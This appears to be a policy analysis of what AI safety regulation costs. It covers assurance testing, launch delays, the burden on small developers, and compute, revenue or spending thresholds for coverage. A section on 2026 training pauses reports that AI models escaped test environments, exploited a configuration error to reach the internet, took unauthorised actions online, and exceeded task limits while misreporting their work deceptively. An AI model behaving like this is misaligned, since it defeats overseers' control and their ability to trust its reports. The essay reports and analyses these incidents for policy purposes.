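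Some safety problems have to be solved only once. If a problem takes $100 million of research to solve and costs almost nothing afterwards, the tax is 100 percent when investment in capability is $100 million, but 1 percent when it reaches $10 billion. Other problems, such as computer security, grow with the technology. If they require $1 of safety spending for every $10 invested in capability, the tax stays at 10 percent. Many technologies probably have both kinds. A technology with both of the problems above would have a tax of 110 percent at $100 million of investment, falling towards 10 percent as investment grows.

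Weak technologies need little safety work, so Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to start low, peak while researchers are still looking for solutions, and later settle at a steady level. He thinks companies' and governments' ability to coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high the peak is, then on how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately more capable than humans. He presents this as a simple conceptual model, which treats capability and safety as single quantities although neither really is.

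Cotton-Barratt's model concerns safety itself, but it also helps explain the cost of assurance. It has a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. For a well-understood technology, the curves are close together, so a small extra investment makes the technology much safer. For AI, the curves may be far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. If they are, a regulator cannot tell from a developer's spending how safe its models are, and needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

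If the price of assurance halves every year while the models become so much more dangerous that the permitted failure rate has to fall tenfold every year, the change in total cost depends on the shape of the cost curve. The table starts with a $60,000 test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. In one column, costs follow the rule of three, so each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate multiplies the total by ten before the fall in price is applied. In the other, each tenfold cut adds the same amount, initially $20,000.

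| Year | Permitted failure rate | Cost under the rule of three | Cost if each tenfold cut adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | $1.5 million | $25,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | $7.5 million | $15,000 |

Under the rule of three, the total cost grows fivefold every year even though each test gets cheaper. In the other column, the same fall in price more than offsets the added cost of the stricter requirement. The price per test would have to fall by 90 percent a year to keep the total cost under the rule of three steady.

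An analyst who adjusts for only one of the two changes will badly misestimate the bill in year 3. Under the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 1 in a million at today's price of $20 per test would cost $60 million, eight times the actual bill. Using the year 3 price but today's requirement of 1 in 1,000 would give an estimate of $7,500, a thousand times too low. If the requirement rose tenfold once and then stayed there, a price that halved every year would bring the bill back to its original level in about three years and four months.

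## Counting delay, competition and the burden on smaller developers

However cheap tests and audits become, the largest costs of a strict rule may be ones that no one is billed for. A developer that has to wait before launching a model loses sales, and its customers may move to a rival that the rule does not cover. Small companies may never enter the market. This section measures the stringency of a delay in days of waiting, and assesses the burden on small developers by comparing companies of different sizes that face the same requirement.

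### What a day of delay costs

The net cost of a delay is

N = D·v − H − L

where the terms are:

- D: the number of days.
- v: the net value lost per day.
- H: the value of the harm that the delay prevents.
- L: the value of what people learn during the delay and can use later.

The size of v depends on whose losses the analyst counts. A developer loses the profit on sales it would have made. Society loses less of that profit if customers buy from a rival instead, because the rival gains much of it. But society also loses the value users would have got from the new model beyond what they would have paid for it, which the developer's accounts leave out.

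H covers only harm that the delay prevents, and postponing harm is worth very little. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer waits six weeks and changes nothing, the same expected loss comes six weeks later, and postponing it is worth about $6 million at a 5 percent discount rate. Nearly all the benefit of a delay therefore has to come from what people do during it.

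### A six-week delay

Suppose a rule delays a new model by 42 days while the developer keeps selling the old one, and the new model would have added $20 million a day in revenue. That is about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, estimated from the first-half revenue of $16.3 billion in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) and the growth rates in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

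All of the figures in this paragraph are assumptions. Half of the extra revenue would have been profit, for this developer or for a rival. Users who do without the new model lose 50 cents of value for every dollar they would have spent, and users who switch to a rival lose 10 cents. The developer also moves 150 engineers, who each cost $600,000 a year, from other products to safety work.

| $ million over 42 days | Rivals get none of the lost sales | Rivals get two-thirds | Rivals get all |
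|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Engineers taken off other products | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Loss to the developer** | **430** | **430** | **430** |
| Users' loss | 420 | 196 | 84 |
| Less rivals' extra profit | 0 | −280 | −420 |
| **Loss to society** | **850** | **346** | **94** |

The developer would report a loss of $430 million in every case, but society's loss could be twice that or less than a quarter of it. A regulator who relies on the developer's figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate society's loss. The middle estimate of that loss, $346 million, is still more than eight times the yearly cost of continuous oversight in the earlier estimate.

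Suppose the safety work also saves $46 million on later models (L). The net cost is then $300 million before counting any harm prevented. If the worst plausible accident would cost $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that accident by at least 0.3 percentage points. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the delay would have to lower the chance by at least 30 percentage points.

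Whether marginal cost rises depends on how v changes as the delay gets longer. Customers may put up with a short wait, then leave once a rival has a better model. The table compares a constant daily loss with one that starts at zero and grows steadily. Both give $346 million at 42 days.

| Length of delay | Cost if every day costs the same | Cost if the daily loss grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $115 million | $38 million |
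| 42 days | $346 million | $346 million |
| 90 days | $741 million | $1.6 billion |

In the last column the total grows with the square of the delay, and by day 90 each further day costs $35 million. There is some reason to expect such growth. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. But that revenue might not disappear without new models, since customers who moved to the newest version might otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

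Delaying training costs money because the developer has usually committed to paying for the chips. At $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million over six weeks. If three-quarters of the chips do other work of equal value during the delay, the loss falls to about $50 million.

### What the pauses of 2026 involved

Several work stoppages by developers in 2026 give some evidence about these terms. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

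OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, so some of what OpenAI learned benefited people outside the company. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

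OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within the limits of its tasks and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so the value lost by cancelling the release was probably smaller than the model's forecast sales.

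Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this pause with OpenAI's. In November Anthropic announced a longer delay to its next model, until January at the earliest. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (Business Today).

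Neither company appears to have put a dollar figure on its pauses. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The best indication of the size of the loss is in months. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

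Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its latest delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. A company could announce a delay that it had already planned for other reasons. A regulator that requires a waiting period would therefore need evidence that the developer waited, such as records of how it used its chips.

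These pauses were also voluntary, so they belong in the baseline. A law that required the same pauses would have added little cost for OpenAI or Anthropic, but more for a competitor that would not otherwise have paused.

### Why fixed costs fall on small developers

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying costs a fixed amount F plus a share s of revenue R, the total as a fraction of revenue is F/R + s. If F is $3 million and s is 0.1 percent, a company with $30 million in revenue pays 10.1 percent of it, while one with $20 billion pays about 0.12 percent. Small water systems had the same problem when complying with limits on arsenic.

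The best-known case in company regulation is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, managers of listed companies must assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. The Illinois audit similarly examines a company's internal controls.

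In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), the GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less on the stock market paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. That ninefold difference overstates the effect of section 404, because it covers the whole audit and small companies would have paid proportionally more even without the act. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) provides a cleaner test. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could postpone compliance, so Iliev compared companies on either side of that line. He found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

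Regulators can reduce a fixed cost by changing what the auditor has to do. In 2007 American regulators told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest controls and adapt their work to the size of the company. A survey the Securities and Exchange Commission published in 2009 found that the average yearly cost of complying with section 404 had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that fall may have come from growing experience with the rules.

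Exempting small firms from AI rules by revenue or training compute is a more direct remedy, but it may not remove the whole burden. A Lawfare article reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them. Large customers might, for instance, demand that every supplier provide the documents the law requires only from the biggest developers. If they do, an estimate of the burden that counts only the companies the law covers will be too low.

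### The apps that left Google's store

The cost of companies leaving the market, or never entering it, is harder to measure than an audit fee. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites the first of these findings.

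The disappearance of a third of all apps may not have hurt consumers much. Most apps have few users, and some that left may have been abandoned or may have misused personal data. Other changes at the time, including Google's rules for its store, could also explain some of the exits.

Janssen and colleagues' estimate that consumer surplus fell by about a third depends mainly on apps that were never created. It comes from an economic model that compares the market in the long run with and without the law. Suppose that without the law developers would have released 1,000 new apps, ten of which would have become popular. If developers can't predict which apps will succeed, a rule that stops half of them also stops about five of the popular ones. If they can predict success, the rule stops the least promising half and users lose very little. The researchers treat success as hard to predict, which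 is plausible for apps but makes the estimated loss large.

The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. It measures only what users gave up, so the law could still have been worthwhile if they valued the extra protection more.

The one-third figure is a poor guide to frontier AI, where a few companies each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model. If one of five developers left, the loss would depend on how much better its models were than the others'. The study is more relevant to the thousands of small companies that build products on top of those models. A rule that applied to these companies could stop some useful products before the public knew about them.

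### When the activity moves elsewhere

A rule that binds only some developers may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a developer's customers would cause 100 serious incidents a year without a rule, and a safeguard prevents 60 percent of the incidents among those who stay. If 30 percent of customers move to an unregulated rival whose models cause incidents at twice the original rate, the remaining customers cause 28 incidents and those who left cause 60, so the total falls only from 100 to 88. If the safeguard costs $6 million, each prevented incident costs $500,000 instead of the $100,000 it would cost if no customers left. If more than about 38 percent of customers move, the rule increases the total number of incidents.

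Some customers seem able to switch quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers with more valuable work may have been more reluctant to leave. The people who most want to avoid misuse safeguards are probably the most willing to switch.

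Some rules are easier to escape by moving abroad than others. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer that moved its headquarters would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. A rule on where companies may train models is easier to escape, because they can build their next data centre in another country.

The most serious form of this objection concerns China. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

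Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Much of the disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. The United States can slow down alone if the work takes a few months, but if it takes ten years, the lead runs out in the first year and continuing at the slower pace requires an agreement.

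### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The wording varied a good deal. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Microsoft and Amazon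 mentioned comparisons with other available models or tools, but said less about what would follow from them.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead.

The rationale for such clauses is that a strict filter mostly drives away honest customers if criminals can already get the same help from another model. Williams and colleagues reply that a developer can rarely measure a rival model's abilities and safeguards well enough to know whether it offers the same help. Some risks also grow with the number of users. If one model gives harmful medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms more people. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

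Small concessions can also add up. If developers take turns accepting 10 percent more risk than the last one did, the accepted risk is 2.6 times as high after ten turns.

Amodei argues that competition for staff can strengthen safeguards, because when applicants choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. He knows Anthropic's recruits, but he also benefits if people believe the claim. Anthropic seems unwilling to rely on this effect alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does.

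A safeguard is cheaper for each developer when a rule requires it of all of them, because they cannot take customers from one another while they wait. In the example of the six-week delay, suppose two-thirds of the new model's extra sales would have come from rivals' customers. If every developer has to wait, each loses only the remaining third, so its lost profit falls from $420 million to $140 million. Users may lose more from a common delay than from a delay at one company, because they have no newer model to switch to.

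Developers could try to arrange this themselves. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities would pause some of its work, and others would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. One version relies entirely on public pressure, which would give each company a reason to carry on while the others waited. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also be breaking competition law. A statute can avoid both problems for the companies it covers. If it covers only half of the competition, though, the developer in the example could still lose about $280 million, twice as much as under a rule that covers everyone.

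## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The total cost of a rule is roughly the number of developers it covers times what each pays, so a regulator has to choose the coverage threshold and the level of stringency together. In the earlier estimate for one large developer, publication cost $0.48 million a year, a yearly audit $4.08 million and continuous oversight $41.08 million. At those prices, $200 million a year would pay for continuous oversight of about five developers, yearly audits of 49, or publication by more than 400. This section measures stringency by these three levels and coverage by the number of developers or models above the threshold.

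A strict rule is affordable only if it covers few developers, and it works only if those developers are the dangerous ones. Regulators cannot observe danger directly, so they have to decide whom to cover using something they can observe.

### The lines in current law

The EU bases its thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used at least 10²³ operations and it can do a wide range of tasks. From 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes systemic risk and applies stricter duties. The American state laws start at 10²⁶ and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU regime covers more models than any state law.

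The tenfold difference in compute greatly affects how affordable an audit is. At the computing price assumed earlier, a yearly audit costs about 3 percent as much as a training run of 10²⁶ operations but 29 percent as much as a run of 10²⁵.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism for developers who think the threshold wrongly covers their model. The European Commission can change the threshold by itself, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

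Regulators can also narrow a wide rule when they enforce it. The Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies in late August, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That would save the regulator money, but every other developer covered by the rule would still have to comply.

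### Choosing what to measure

A good threshold for coverage tracks both risk and ability to pay, and is easy to check and hard to avoid. No available measure does well on all four criteria.

| Line | Tracks risk | Tracks ability to pay | Cheap to check | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, and less than it used to | Partly, while computing stays expensive | Fairly | Partly |
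| Revenue | Poorly | Well | Yes, from company accounts | Fairly |
| Spending on AI research or computing | Partly | Well | Fairly, once the law defines AI research | Fairly |
| Measured capability | Best in principle | Poorly | No | Partly |

These ratings are judgements. Revenue is rated the worst indicator of risk because a developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company may have no revenue. A revenue threshold is still useful as a second condition because it exempts companies that could not pay for an audit.

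*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages of using compute to decide which models are covered: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. The report still advises against using compute alone. It considers measured risk and observed impact promising but hard to use. For instance, the developer of an open model may not know what people do with it.

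A capability threshold is also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule requires tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought them under the rule.

Some definitions compare models with one another instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. If progress stalled, few new models would qualify, however dangerous they were. Brundage and colleagues, who use a similar definition, point out that such definitions also miss specialised models that score poorly on general tests but are dangerous in one field. They suggest that there could be several criteria, with a model covered if it meets any one of them.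 The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly.

### How many models will pass a fixed line

The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ operations was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many will follow by extrapolating trends in investment, chips and the number of models, and adds a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The table combines the paper's totals with an invented compliance cost of $2 million a year per model and assumes that every model stays in use.

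| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | By 2030 | Yearly cost in 2027 | Yearly cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | $20 million | $122 million |
| Median | 30 | 235 | $60 million | $470 million |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | $160 million | $1.06 billion |

In the median scenario, the number of models nearly doubles every year, and so does the total cost. The cost per model would have to fall by nearly half every year to keep the total constant. The total is lower if developers pay only once per model, at launch. About 68 new models a year would then cost an average of $137 million a year between 2027 and 2030.

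These projections are from May 2025 and are probably too low for later years. Epoch AI counts only notable models and ignores new versions that developers build on an existing training run. For a threshold far below the frontier, the total number of published models could easily be four times the projected number.

A compute threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of covered models manageable. In the median scenario, only 11 new models a year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, though the other scenarios range from 3 to 56. At $2 million each, assurance for 11 models would cost $22 million a year. To keep pace with the trend of 4.6-fold annual growth, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 would have to rise to about 10²⁸ by 2030.

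The drawback of raising the threshold is that a model can fall below it without becoming any safer. If a model trained in 2027 can help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable one trained in 2030 can do so too, and by then many more companies may be able to build one. Raising the threshold makes sense if defences have improved in the meantime, or if the rule is meant for dangers that appear first in frontier models. The growing number of models is a weaker reason to raise it, because it may mean that the danger has spread.

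### Why compute has become a weaker signal

Compute became a popular threshold for regulation when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining them on more text with more chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track who was scaling up by following chips and energy, and roughly predict a new model's abilities from its training inputs.

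Several developments have weakened that connection. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, uses extra computing to reason before it answers, and performs better the more time it gets. Its successor o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later, although Ball and Ramakrishnan say it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also point out that a system could run hundreds of small models together, none of them above that threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds count computing at run time, but still considers them a useful first screen.

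Training has also become cheaper for developers that follow the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The new model gets much of the teacher's ability without the cost of the teacher's training. Developers can also fine-tune or expand an existing model, or reuse parts of it.

Outsiders find it hard to check how much compute was used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures from developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above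 the EU threshold of 10²⁵. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out.

### Rules for counting compute

The laws leave room to argue about what counts as training. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from a saved version, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. States could answer such questions differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

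*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for closing such gaps. The main rule is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including spending on teacher models, data generated by other models, and discarded versions. The table applies this rule to an invented model.

| Activity | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Final run only | Casper and colleagues' rules |
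|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training a teacher model | 3 | – | 3 |
| Generating training data | 1 | – | 1 |
| Discarded versions | 2 | – | 2 |
| Tests for security risks only | 0.5 | – | – |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **6** | **12** |

The model's count is 6 × 10²⁵ if only the final training run is included, well below the American threshold, but the fuller count of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which its developer said cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of developing the stronger model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned from.

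Under the principles, developers would not count work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a safety test does not push a model over the threshold. They would have to justify each such exemption in an itemised report that others can audit, because much safety work also makes models more capable. Developers also would not count free, open models and data from others, because nobody can reliably trace what those cost to make. A developer could abuse this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so regulators may want to count anything the developer itself released in about the previous six months.

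The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates and require regular updates, perhaps every three or six months. They also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and reaching either one is enough for coverage. This makes coverage harder to avoid, because a developer can spend a lot while using little compute by paying people to write its training data, or use a lot of compute while spending little by generating the data with a model.

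### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by covering companies. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

They argue that some of the most serious risks come from what a company does rather than from the properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly harmless alone might be dangerous together if one is a skilled agent and the other has detailed knowledge of pathogens. A company-wide rule also spares regulators from deciding when an updated model counts as new. Regulators could instead require regular reports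 on any major new abilities the company has found. The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so the cutoff for coverage would need less updating.

The cost argument is also strong. The two authors estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier models. If the rule covers ten companies and each pays for a yearly audit, the total is about $41 million a year. Releasing more models doesn't raise that total, provided it doesn't make a company's audit take longer.

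Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on company characteristics may also cover huge companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI reduces this problem, but a car maker and a regulator could still disagree about which projects qualify.

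A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for regulating those companies. They still think the leading firms would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those firms first. That seems right, and it supports using a threshold based on the company for the strictest duties. But such a threshold is a poor basis for a rule meant to prevent every developer from releasing a model that helps people build weapons.

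Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design in which one large training run brings the whole company under the rule. California's law already works partly this way, since its compute and revenue thresholds decide which companies face its heavier duties.

### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives developers near it a reason to stay below it. Suppose continuous oversight begins at $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit. If crossing the threshold adds $41 million in costs, the company needs another $205 million in sales before it is better off than it was just below. It might delay a product or move sales into the next year to avoid that. A compute threshold is even easier to avoid, because a developer can stop a training run at 99 percent of the limit and lose almost no capability.

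Graduated duties reduce what a developer gains by staying below any one threshold. The table introduces the same three levels at three revenue thresholds, again using invented thresholds and a 20 percent profit margin.

| Revenue line | Duty that begins there | Added cost | Extra sales needed to cover it | As a share of revenue at the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Publication | $0.48 million | $2.4 million | 2.4% |
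| $500 million | Yearly audit | $3.6 million | $18 million | 3.6% |
| $5 billion | Continuous oversight | $37 million | $185 million | 3.7% |

With a single threshold at $500 million, the corresponding share is 41 percent. The graduated version also puts the largest cost on companies that can pay it, which matters because fixed costs are a greater burden on small firms. However, regulators have to check and defend three thresholds instead of one.

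The EU's rules are also graduated. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes basic duties for all general-purpose models, fewer for open-source ones, and stricter duties for any model with systemic risk. However, most of the added work begins at once at 10²⁵ FLOP, a step that Digital Magazin calls a change of regime.

### Ten invented developers

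Any practical threshold will cover some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones, and which threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. The table sorts ten invented developers by a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a spending threshold of $1 billion a year. A developer counts as "dangerous" if a perfect test would find abilities that the rule is meant to control.

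| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI research spending | Dangerous | Above compute line | Above spending line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁷ | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10²⁷ | $9 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 4 × 10²⁶ | $800 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | 2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | No | Yes | No |
| F | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | No | Yes | No |
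| G | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | No | Yes | No |
| H (distils a stronger model) | 6 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | Yes | No | No |
| I (car maker exploring AI) | 3 × 10²⁵ | $1.2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| J | 1 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | No | No | No |

Covering a harmless developer wastes the cost of compliance, while the net loss from missing a dangerous one is the harm the rule would have prevented minus that cost. For example, if a yearly audit cut a dangerous developer's annual chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent an expected $20 million of harm a year. If continuous oversight cut the chance by 0.6 points, it would prevent $60 million.

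| | Compute line | Spending line |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 7 | 4 |
| Wrongly included | 3 (E, F, G) | 1 (I) |
| Wrongly missed | 1 (H) | 2 (D, H) |
| Cost of errors with a yearly audit | $28 million | $36 million |
| Cost of errors with continuous oversight | $142 million | $79 million |

The wider compute line is better for the audit, and the narrower spending line is better for continuous oversight. The compute line covers three more developers than the spending line, and one of them, D, is dangerous. The wider line is worthwhile if the harm prevented at D exceeds the three developers' combined compliance cost, which is $12 million for audits and $123 million for continuous oversight. If an accident would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, continuous oversight prevents $600 million of harm at D, and the compute line is better for both audits and continuous oversight.

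Under the original assumption of a $10 billion accident, a regulator can do slightly better by using both lines. Auditing all seven developers above the compute line prevents harm worth $51 million more than the audits cost. Continuous oversight of just A, B and C, the only developers above both lines, has a net benefit of $57 million. Overseeing those three continuously and auditing D, E, F and G raises the net benefit to $60 million.

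None of these rules covers H, which built a dangerous model cheaply. A quick capability test for developers below the thresholds could identify it. At $10,000 per model, the price limit in O'Keefe and Frazier's example of an automatability trigger, testing one model each from H, I and J would cost $30,000. Finding and auditing H would be worth about $16 million a year, so even a test that missed half of all dangerous models would be worth far more than it cost. Brundage and colleagues suggest the opposite correction, letting technically expert regulators quickly exempt developers such as E, F and G.

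## Deciding how strict the rule should be

After deciding which developers to cover, a regulator must decide how much to demand of them. The starting point is to set stringency where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. The measure of stringency here is the highest chance of failure a rule allows, except where economists' models use the share of national income spent on safety.

### A square-root rule for testing

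Suppose a model will face one situation in which failure would cost H dollars, and testers can stage that situation beforehand. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of failure is below p costs about k/p, where k is three times the price of a test. That bill plus the expected harm is

k/p + Hp.

A slightly stricter limit costs k/p² per unit of risk removed and saves H. The two are equal, and the total is lowest, when

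p = √(k/H).

At $100 per test, k is $300. If failure would cost $10 billion, the best limit is about 1.7 in 10,000.

| Permitted chance of failure | Testing | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $30,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 | $10 million | $10.3 million |
| 1.7 in 10,000 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $3.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
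| 1 in 100,000 | $30 million | $100,000 | $30.1 million |

A limit twice as strict or half as strict as the best one raises the total cost by only a quarter, while a tenfold error raises it fivefold. Because the best p depends on the square root of H, a regulator would have to misjudge H by a factor of 100 to get p wrong by a factor of ten.

If failure would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the best limit is ten times stricter and testing costs $17 million. The same is true if the model will face the $10 billion situation 100 times.

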